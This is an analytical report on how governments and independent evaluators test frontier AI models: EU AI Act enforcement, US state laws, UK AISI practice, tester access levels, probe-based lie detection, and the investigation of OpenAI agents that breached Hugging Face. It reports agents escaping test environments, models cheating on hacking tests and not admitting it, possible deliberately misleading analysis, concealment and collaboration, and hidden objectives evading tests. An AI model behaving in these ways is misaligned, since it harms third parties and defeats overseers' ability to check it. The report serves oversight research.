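The AI Office opened with a 60-member scientific panel, a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

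The European Commission sent its first formal requests to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but this is hard to reconcile with Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, which reported on the requests on 26 August.

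One set of questions went to developers of the most advanced models, which the Commission did not name, and covered security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. The widely reported figure of 30 companies therefore relates more to copyright and transparency than to safety testing.

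Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which may misleadingly suggest that a reply is optional. According to Mondaq, companies can decline to answer simple requests about AI systems, though they can be fined for answering falsely. Article 91 has no such exception for developers of general-purpose models. They "shall supply" the information the Commission requests, and Article 101 lists failure to comply as a ground for a fine.

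The Commission then used sharper language but did not change its formal steps. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and mentioned recall as an option in extreme cases (KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026)). He was responding to a series of incidents in which AI agents had left their test environments and reached other organisations' systems. The Commission also said it was building its own secure test environments (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)), which suggests it was not yet equipped to run the deepest evaluations its rules allow.

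In October, after Virkkunen had convened the scientific panel, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic another request for information, this time about the incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* incorrectly called this an investigation. The two companies got further questions on 6 November. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reported that Virkkunen wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which of them took place in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. All the companies had answered the August letters by then, and the AI Office was still analysing the replies.

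Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December, or perhaps January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information. It has announced no evaluation under Article 92, no corrective measure and no fine.

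Any proceedings would first have to establish that the Act applies. It largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the incidents happened during tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that some legal experts therefore think the Act does not cover them. A Commission official told journalists that the Act would not apply during testing, but would if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. Bloomberg's sources offered another theory, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A court may well accept either argument for applying the Act, but neither would give the Commission a general right to examine a model that a developer is still testing in private, which is when AISI and CAISI do much of their work.

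### American states and Congress

State laws rely much less on government testers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but neither law creates a state laboratory that tests models.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
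| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. Developers must report how much they use outside evaluators, but the law does not require them to use any, so a company can comply by truthfully reporting that it had no outside evaluation.

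SB 53 requires developers to report only some safety incidents. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents did not trigger this duty. The law defines a "critical safety incident" in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk, and the relevant part of the definition covers only behaviour outside an evaluation. Legislators could have had good reasons for that exemption, since a company should be free to provoke bad behaviour in a closed test, but they apparently did not expect a test to reach a real company.

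Two other Californian proposals would have had the state oversee private auditors. The 2025 text of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers, and certified developers would have received some protection in lawsuits. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct, but it would not have required any developer to undergo an audit.

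Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, favour a similar division of labour. They want private auditors, commercial and non-profit, to have deep access to confidential information, because they doubt that governments alone would have the expertise, capacity and agility. A separate non-profit would audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that check American companies' accounts. The government would give the non-profit authority by approving its standards. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would presumably get some of this work, which is a reason to read the argument for private auditors with some care, although these contributors also know the practical difficulties better than most.

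The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a federal bill, dates from July 2026. Its sponsor, Lori Trahan, wants a civilian agency in charge. Federal audit requirements for frontier developers were still proposals when Goyal and colleagues surveyed the field on 25 November.

### The British debate

Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, but he defended the voluntary system. AISI already had pre-release access to the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). As of 6 August, the government had neither announced mandatory testing nor committed to introducing it.

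As eWEEK noted, a British statute would have to specify whether the duty covers only the base model or also the agents built on it. Narayan spoke of core models, and covering only those would leave out the risks that tools add. Covering every agent could extend the duty to many companies that have never trained a model.

### For and against compulsion

The best argument for a legal duty is that it also covers companies that would not volunteer. A voluntary system tends to attract the least worrying companies, or at least those most concerned about their reputation. Narayan named three developers that give AISI access before release. The Commission could write to companies on three continents, including those that had stayed away from its informal talks, and Virkkunen says they all replied to the safety questions.

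A legal duty also makes it harder for developers to stop giving governments access. When the Trump administration asked developers not to share new models with AISI before release, AISI had no legal power to require access. A developer that sells in Europe could not cite such a request to justify refusing the Commission. It could still withhold the model from the European market, which would leave European customers without it and limit what the law can achieve.

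Developers that cooperate voluntarily set the terms of access, even after an incident. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. The Commission would not have to accept any of those limits in an evaluation under Article 92, if it could show that the Act applied.

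The Commission has so far been slower than AISI. AISI ran its cyber tests of two of the newest models on 25–28 July, and the results were public by 6 August. The Commission sent its letters on 24 August and was still analysing the answers 11 weeks later, without having tested anything itself as far as is publicly known. The comparison is a little unfair, because AISI was doing research and the Commission may be preparing a case that has to stand up in court. But an agency that can impose a fine of hundreds of millions of euros has to be careful, which slows it down while developers keep releasing new models.

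The expertise problem seems easier to fix, because the Commission can appoint outside experts and hire more of its own. In the months before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*, which is few people for dozens of companies.

It is harder to say whether compulsion makes companies less candid. An engineer on friendly terms with a testing institute might mention a strange result informally, whereas a formal letter from Brussels goes to the legal department, and Article 91 expressly allows lawyers to reply. Mätzler recalls the office's approach before August as very cooperative, and one would expect compulsion to put that cooperation at risk. Virkkunen's experience gives some support to this worry. Companies must report serious incidents to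 her office and have done so, yet she said that she still lacked the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing. If so, neither a fine nor a good relationship would have produced the information, and someone would have had to examine the systems directly.

CCIA Europe and Trump make different versions of the competitiveness argument. CCIA Europe argues that an order against a general-purpose model could also disable the many products that depend on it, and that recalling a model with published weights may be technically impossible. Trump argues that the EU uses its technology laws to target American companies. Newsit notes that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could worsen relations with Washington, and this could make the Commission hesitate regardless of the evidence. The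 law is still useful, but its deterrent effect depends on developers believing that the Commission would use it.

Martino Lena accepts that legal access is necessary but doubts that it is enough. Developers still decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and no rule requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make companies disclose what they chose without dictating the choice. This would help the AI Office compare two developers' reports, but it wouldn't help the office see a model before release. For that, the Commission probably still depends on the developer's goodwill, despite its powers.

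## What testers are allowed to see and use

Access to a frontier model can mean anything from a chat window to the model's weights, whether the developer agrees to give it or the law requires it. The EU's Code of Practice asks for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to define it. The paper considers separately what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

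### From the public interface to the weights

Testers with the least access use the same product as any customer. They learn what the public could get out of the model, and the developer exposes nothing it does not already sell. But the safeguards hide some of the model's abilities, and query limits may keep testers from collecting enough answers for a reliable result. The test also comes too late to influence the release.

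Before release, developers can instead give testers a version of the model with reduced safeguards. They might switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers, or provide a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers can then measure how much dangerous help the model could give if its safeguards failed. Such a version is also dangerous if misused. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses it to carry out a cyberattack.

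Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers may ask to read this reasoning trace (or chain of thought) in full. The trace helps them distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that refuses or holds back. For example, if a model works out the right answer to a chemistry question in its trace but then gives a wrong one, a test that scored only answers would underestimate the model's ability. Competitors would also want the raw trace, because anyone who collects enough of a model's output can train a rival model on it, a practice called distillation.

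Charnock and colleagues count all of this as black-box access, because testers see only what goes into the model and what comes out. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), uses the same scheme but counts raw traces as grey-box access. A contract for "black-box access" could therefore leave it unclear whether testers may read the traces.

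Grey-box access usually includes token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Without these probabilities, testers have to measure how often a model gives a dangerous answer by asking repeatedly and counting. If the model gives such an answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who tries 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of missing it. The probabilities can help testers estimate such rare behaviour more directly. Sharing them also exposes technical secrets, since researchers have used them to work out details of a model's internal structure, such as its size.

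Fine-tuning is extra training on a small set of chosen examples. Testers use it to find out what a model could do if someone trained it to stop refusing requests or to do specialist tasks better, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on the model's abilities than prompting alone. This matters most for models that customers can fine-tune and for those with published weights. The training examples that worked best would also help an attacker, so testers and developers both have to protect them.

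With white-box access, testers can examine the model's weights and its activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a prompt. They can change the activations to see how the answer changes, or look for patterns that appear when the model states something false. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that some safety claims need this kind of evidence. A model that hides an objective during testing can give the same answers as a model without one, so good answers cannot rule out a hidden objective, particularly if the model can tell that it is being tested. Seth and Sankarapu accept, however, that methods for reading a model's internals are not yet mature enough to verify these claims.

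A model's weights are the most sensitive thing a developer can share, because anyone who copies them has the model. Testers do not need a copy, because the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and send only the requested measurements through an API. This reduces the risk, but someone with enough activations and gradients (which show how small changes would alter the output) could still reconstruct parts of the model.

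### Documents, logs and staff

Testers can misread the results of even a thorough test if they know little about how the developer built and configured the model. For example, a model might not answer a dangerous question because it lacks the knowledge, or because the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, forbid it. A tester who has read the system prompt can more easily tell which reason applies. Sharing the prompt has little downside for the developer, although an attacker who has read it can write better-targeted prompts.

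Knowing what is in the training data helps testers anticipate what the model has learned. A developer might disclose only which topics it excluded, give the proportion of material with both harmless and harmful uses, or let testers search the data themselves. With more access, testers know better where to look for dangerous knowledge, but the developer also reveals more of its methods for selecting and filtering data, which competitors could imitate.

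The developer's own test results help outsiders find gaps in its testing. Full transcripts can show whether a low score reflects a limit of the model or a badly designed test, and whether the company measured the model only with its safeguards on. They may also contain hazardous details, such as information about particular pathogens. A developer can instead give a short attestation, as OpenAI did when it told METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. This reveals almost nothing, but the tester has to trust the company.

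Logs record what a model did outside the test, so they are essential after an incident. They may also contain customers' private conversations and details of the company's security. Staff can explain what the documents leave out, such as why a manager overruled a warning, but they can easily end up discussing unreleased products.

An audit of a company may depend more on company records than on the model's weights. If a developer claims that only 20 employees can use an unreleased model, an auditor needs the list of accounts and the access logs, because the model's activations can't confirm this. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine governance records and the allocation of computing power as well as the model, and to interview staff. They propose four levels of assurance, ranging from the best current practice to an audit that could rule out significant deception by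 the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.

### Time and computing power

The Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of models with systemic risk. But AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. With one to three weeks, testers can run tests they already have and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually don't have time to design new tests, build tools for the particular model or repeat a test that went wrong. The review period in the American executive order would be up to 30 calendar days, which is about as long as the Code's 20 business days.

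A longer testing period also has drawbacks. The developer has to assign staff to help the testers and may have to delay its launch, and the model may change during testing.

Testers also need enough computing power to use their access. AISI found that agents looked more capable when it raised the usual caps on computing effort, so a small computing budget can make a model look safer than it is. A low limit on queries also restricts what testers can do, even if the developer has granted them many permissions.

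### How much deeper access is worth

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) is the best-known case for deeper access. As Hurel and colleagues summarise it, testers who see only outputs can try a limited number of inputs, are biased in which ones they choose, and may misidentify what caused an answer. The paper calls for giving auditors white-box access and documentation about how the developer built the model.

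Charnock and colleagues apply this argument to tests for dangerous capabilities, but suggest different levels of access depending on the release. Black-box access with basic information might be enough for a minor update, and grey-box access for a model with significantly greater capabilities. White-box access might suit a step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the tests. Casper co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one, so they are not independent support for each other. This paper also relies on existing literature and discussions with experts, and does not measure what testers would gain at each level.

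Goyal and colleagues measured this for three audit tasks. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor, and varied its size, the amount of data it got and its access to the model. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final output. Higher levels added the score or probabilities behind that output, and then the model's hidden layers, starting with the one closest to the output. The team ran each combination of settings 64 times.

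| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much do predictions differ, on average, between two groups of people? | Does the reported response belong to the auditor's query, or did the developer swap in another? | Did the model lie in its reply? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
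| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

If an audit with more access and less data were as good as one with less access and more data, the auditor could trade one for the other. This would help in negotiations, because a developer that refuses to show its model's internals might agree to more queries.

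For the fairness task, a larger probe or more queries could substitute for deeper access. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 as long as the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who collects enough outputs has nearly everything needed to estimate it.

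The manipulation task gave the opposite result. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the probability that it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5 regardless of its size or how much data it had. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, mainly when the probe also had access to more of the model.

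Even with these gains, the average score with full access is only about 0.69, although that average includes the smallest probes and datasets. So an auditor who suspects a developer of passing off false responses as genuine needs access to the model's internals, but may still often be wrong.

Access also mattered most for detecting lies, but access to one hidden layer was nearly as good as access to several. The layer closest to the output added 0.13 to the score on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes without access to hidden layers scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts, slightly below the 0.92 that probes with one layer scored with 100. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, probes scored 0.98. With that many transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

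The value of access depended on the model. Probes that used only the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. Full access added 0.21 to the first score but only 0.08 to the second. Mistral's model was also the only one where more data could make up for not seeing the hidden layers. If officials based an access rule on tests of one model, it might therefore be too strict or too lax for another.

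The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were absent from their training data. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On lies in which a model changed its answer under pressure, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 with the most data, no better than chance. Extra data made the results on new kinds of lies slightly worse on average, possibly because the probes became too closely fitted to the lies in their training data.

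This is a reason for caution about a result that Seth and Sankarapu cite, in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A probe can be excellent at detecting the kind of deception its designers had in mind and still miss another kind. Deeper access helps testers build better probes, but they cannot know in advance which kinds of deception they will need to detect.

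The experiments cover only a small part of what government testers do. The small classifiers had five input features each, and the lies came from a benchmark in which researchers had told the models to deceive. The researchers also knew the right answers, but real auditors don't. Some of the plots show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which probably makes the probes look better than they are. However, a better-designed probe might perform better with the same access. The experiments also did not include access to weights and training data.

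None of the tasks resembled a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, so the results do not refute Charnock and colleagues. The finding that more compute rarely helped in two of the tasks does not contradict AISI either, because it refers to the size of the auditor's probe, whereas AISI gave more compute to the model being tested.

In an auditing game that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with access to the weights and training data discovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. A hidden objective is closer to the fear behind many government tests. But because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, it is hard to say how much the weights contributed.

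### Why developers refuse

Developers refuse deeper access mainly to protect trade secrets. A model's training data, settings or reasoning may reveal the methods that make it better than other models. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work with several companies could unintentionally pass on what they have learned. Theft of the weights would be worse, because the thief would have the finished model and could remove its safeguards.

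User privacy is a separate concern, especially for logs and training data. An investigator studying how a model behaved with real customers may have to read their medical or legal questions. Researchers have extracted training data even through an ordinary API, so restricting testers to black-box access does not fully protect that data.

Companies sometimes refuse access for practical reasons. According to the British government's 2025 plan for private AI assurance, which Hurel and colleagues quote, evaluators struggled to get information partly because AI companies had no established way of providing it. Helping testers also takes staff time.

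Hurel and colleagues tried to make the security objections more precise. They held three workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including some from the developers. They produced a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. "High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without the access, "medium" that the access meaningfully helps, and "low" that its contribution is indirect or limited. Part of the matrix is below, with a dash where they found no applicable risk.

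| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Jailbreaks | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

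The matrix supports developers' reluctance to let testers change a model's internals, which the study rates as the riskiest kind of access overall. It gives less support to refusing everything beyond queries. Ordinary queries already carry a high risk of jailbreaks, and the risk of letting testers read the internals comes largely from theft and leaks, which developers can reduce by keeping the weights on their own machines. Stolen passwords and forgotten accounts add risk at nearly every level of access. Familiar measures such as two-factor login and accounts that expire automatically would help.

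The ratings are expert judgements, which the study calls indicative. Google funded the work. It covers private evaluators but not government regulators, so its ratings may not apply directly to AISI or the AI Office. Few of its examples involve evaluators. The closest is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak shows that outside access can go badly wrong, but Meta had handed over the model without restricting access to it, which a developer today would not need to do.

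### On-site rooms, classified facilities and secure enclaves

A developer can bring testers to its offices instead of sending out a model. The testers work on the developer's computers, read sensitive documents in a supervised room and leave the originals behind. The developer can screen visitors, escort them and give them accounts that expire when the work ends. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. These measures protect the developer well, but they also let it watch the testers work and perhaps learn the test questions.

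CAISI's May 2026 agreements provide for testing in classified facilities, which keeps the government's test questions secret from the developer. But if the developer installs a copy of its model in such a facility, it has to trust the government to protect the weights.

A secure enclave could let testers run their questions on a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions. The enclave is a sealed part of a computer's hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated even from the machine's owner. In principle, the developer and the testers first agree on a program. The developer then loads the weights, the testers load their questions, and the enclave releases only the results that both have approved.

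Charnock and colleagues consider enclaves promising but not ready for reliable use at scale. Enclaves don't yet handle large computations efficiently enough, and they require all parties to be online at the same time. They also seem better suited to a fixed set of questions than to an open-ended search, in which testers change their plans when they notice something odd.

Another technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets someone prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data behind it. A developer could use one to show that a response came from the stated model and input, which Goyal and colleagues struggled to establish with their manipulation probes. This technique also needs to become more efficient before developers can use it routinely on large models.

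### The Hugging Face investigation

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how these limits work in practice. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would work with METR on an assessment "of the model behavior", according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That wording implied that OpenAI's own conduct would not be the main subject.

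The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who worked under contract to METR. Their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, sets out the seven questions they agreed with OpenAI on 29 July:

1. Which models were involved, and were they for internal use, testing or release?
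2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
7. Did the design of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The agreement excluded questions about how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. It also excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. A regulator would probably have wanted to start with some of these questions.

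OpenAI limited the investigators' review to 26 June–13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, 7–13 July, and nearly all the material the investigators reviewed dates from those days. The review did not cover earlier misbehaviour in training, from May onwards, or a compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

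The team initially had two days at OpenAI's offices but returned twice, for a total of six days. During the first two visits, it worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, OpenAI provided a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators say the return visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report.

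The investigators had unusually good access in some respects. The transcripts they received included raw reasoning traces, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and often got it. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 over the six days. OpenAI also raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

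The investigators needed this computing power because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, and it made mistakes they did not catch for some time. The model had also taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that its analysis was deliberately misleading. Extensive access to records is less useful if the only practical way to read them is with a model under investigation.

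The investigators could not run the main model involved, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This explanation makes the restriction look less like an attempt to keep outsiders away, but Goyal and colleagues mention only the restriction, not the explanation. Whatever the reason, the investigators could not rerun the model to check their interpretation of its behaviour.

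OpenAI let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. For intellectual property reasons, it limited direct quotations from the reasoning traces to 30, while the private version of the report had more than 100. It also removed some details of how it trained and used the main model. The investigators were able to state on the first page that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This gives some reassurance to readers who trust the investigators.

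One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called the terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates American plane crashes. Unlike the board, METR depends on companies to keep inviting it. The three investigators wrote that they had worried about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. They said this worry influenced some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating redactions, but that they stood by their conclusions.

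## How a round of testing runs, and what has gone wrong

The Hugging Face investigators agreed on their questions with OpenAI only after the breach. In a planned round of testing, the two sides can agree on most of the questions beforehand. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes the institute's routine in detail. Parts of that routine were still only plans, and agents have since made testing harder, but more recent tests seem to follow roughly the same steps.

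### Before the model arrives

A round starts when the developer tells the testers that a new model is coming. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer chooses when to tell them. Late notice is a problem for the testers because a good test can take far longer to build than to run. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for hacking tests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

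AISI therefore tries to have its tests ready before it gets a model. In 2024 it wrote that its staff designed, reviewed and approved the experiments, and drafted the report, before they began setting up the model. It compared this to preregistration, the scientific practice of recording a study's plan before collecting data. The plan covers the tasks, the scoring rules, the human or model results to compare against, and the kind of headline claims the report will make. Testers settle the final prompts and settings later, because they can only tune them once they have the model. Preregistration gives research directors and outside advisers time to find mistakes, and it makes it harder to choose a convenient measure after seeing the results.

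The testers choose which risks to test for. In 2024 AISI concentrated on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on people and society, agents that act without supervision, and the strength of safeguards. It favoured risks that could cause the most harm and those where the government knew something that others did not. For each risk, it tried to map how a model's ability could lead to actual harm, and to build the test around that path. For example, a test for misuse by inexperienced attackers should use prompts like those an inexperienced person would write. Testing too narrowly is a common mistake. AISI found that a model's performance varied greatly between kinds of cyber task, so a low score on one kind is weak evidence of how the model would do on the others.

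### Delivery, elicitation and runs

The developer decides which version of the model to deliver. AISI asked for the version customers would get, a helpful-only version, and regular technical discussions with the company's own evaluators. To gain time, AISI considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and are similar enough to the final one, but it had not worked out how to define "similar enough".

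This problem came up again in December 2026, after AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards against risky cyber requests, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The reply is relevant to what the public can do with the model, but it does little to weaken AISI's finding about the model's ability, because AISI deliberately tested it without those safeguards.

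During elicitation, the testers decide how hard to push the model, within the time and access they have. AISI keeps the tasks it uses for tuning separate from the ones it scores, since a set-up tuned on the scored tasks would make the model look better than it is. If testers spend three weeks getting the best out of one model and three days on the next, a difference in scores may reflect only the difference in effort.

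AISI planned to test in tiers, using slow, expensive methods only where quicker ones had found something worrying.

| Tier | What it includes | What prompts it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | A quick search for possible concerns | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Tailored elicitation, new attack strategies, some expert red-teaming | A relevant increase in ability in the light tier | 1–2 weeks |
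| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes studies of how much the model helps people | A large jump in ability, or worrying standard results | Several weeks |

A model that triggered all three tiers would probably need more than a month of testing. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, which is barely enough for the light tier. If the light tests miss a dangerous ability, testers won't start the more intensive ones, and AISI acknowledged that it did not know how often this would happen.

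Agents have made test runs longer. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that in the Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the older GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At the older model's speed, testers with one week could complete only three runs in a row. They can run many copies at once, but if they discover on the fourth day that the set-up is faulty, they may not have time to start again.

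### Grading and expert review

For open-ended questions, AISI has another language model grade the answers against a marking scheme written by experts, and it checks the grader against scores from human experts. Many hacking tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent has to find a piece of data hidden in a target computer. These are easy to score automatically, but a captured flag doesn't prove that the model has the skill the test was meant to measure, because the model may have cheated. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit this when asked, so someone has to check how the model got the flag. According to its list of posts, AISI has since released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to examine closely.

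Experts also test models directly by trying to get help with a particular harmful task, or by giving the model a broad goal and seeing how far it gets. This gives more insight than automated scores, but it takes so much of the experts' time that AISI usually tried each scenario only once, so a single lucky or unlucky answer could affect the conclusion.

Reviewers can miss basic errors too. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped AISI build Zero Energy, and the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Even so, AISI misconfigured a router, so the models started with more access to internal systems than it had intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every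 time, so the error did not make the test easy. But the results do not show whether the newer models could have succeeded from the planned starting point. AISI said it would test both starting points in the next version.

### Feedback, fixes and release

The testers report to the developer privately before release, if they finish in time. They have to decide how much to explain, because the developer needs enough detail to trust a finding and fix the problem, while the testers want to keep their methods secret for use on the next model. In 2024 AISI was still working out how to tell a company about findings that might affect national security.

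The developer then decides what to fix, whether to invite a retest and when to release the model. A software flaw may take a day to fix, while a weakness in the design of the safeguards can take much longer. Fixes made just before launch are the most likely to be released without a retest.

After release, AISI wanted to test again whenever a major update, a new tool or a newly discovered attack might have made its results out of date. It also uses released models as a baseline for new ones. Sometimes testers can only examine a model after release. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Anthropic also withheld its model Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release testing. eWEEK's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that a later review can still find problems, but that AISI missed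 the period when Anthropic could have changed the safeguards before launch.

### Repeated safeguard testing with Anthropic and OpenAI

AISI's work with OpenAI on safeguards began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). AISI looked for ways around prototypes of OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI tried again. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations of its systems so that AISI could follow up on its findings.

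This produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, some by correcting how it enforced its usage policies, and some by further training the classifiers that screen for harmful content. A single test might have found several of these weaknesses, but it could not have shown whether the fixes worked.

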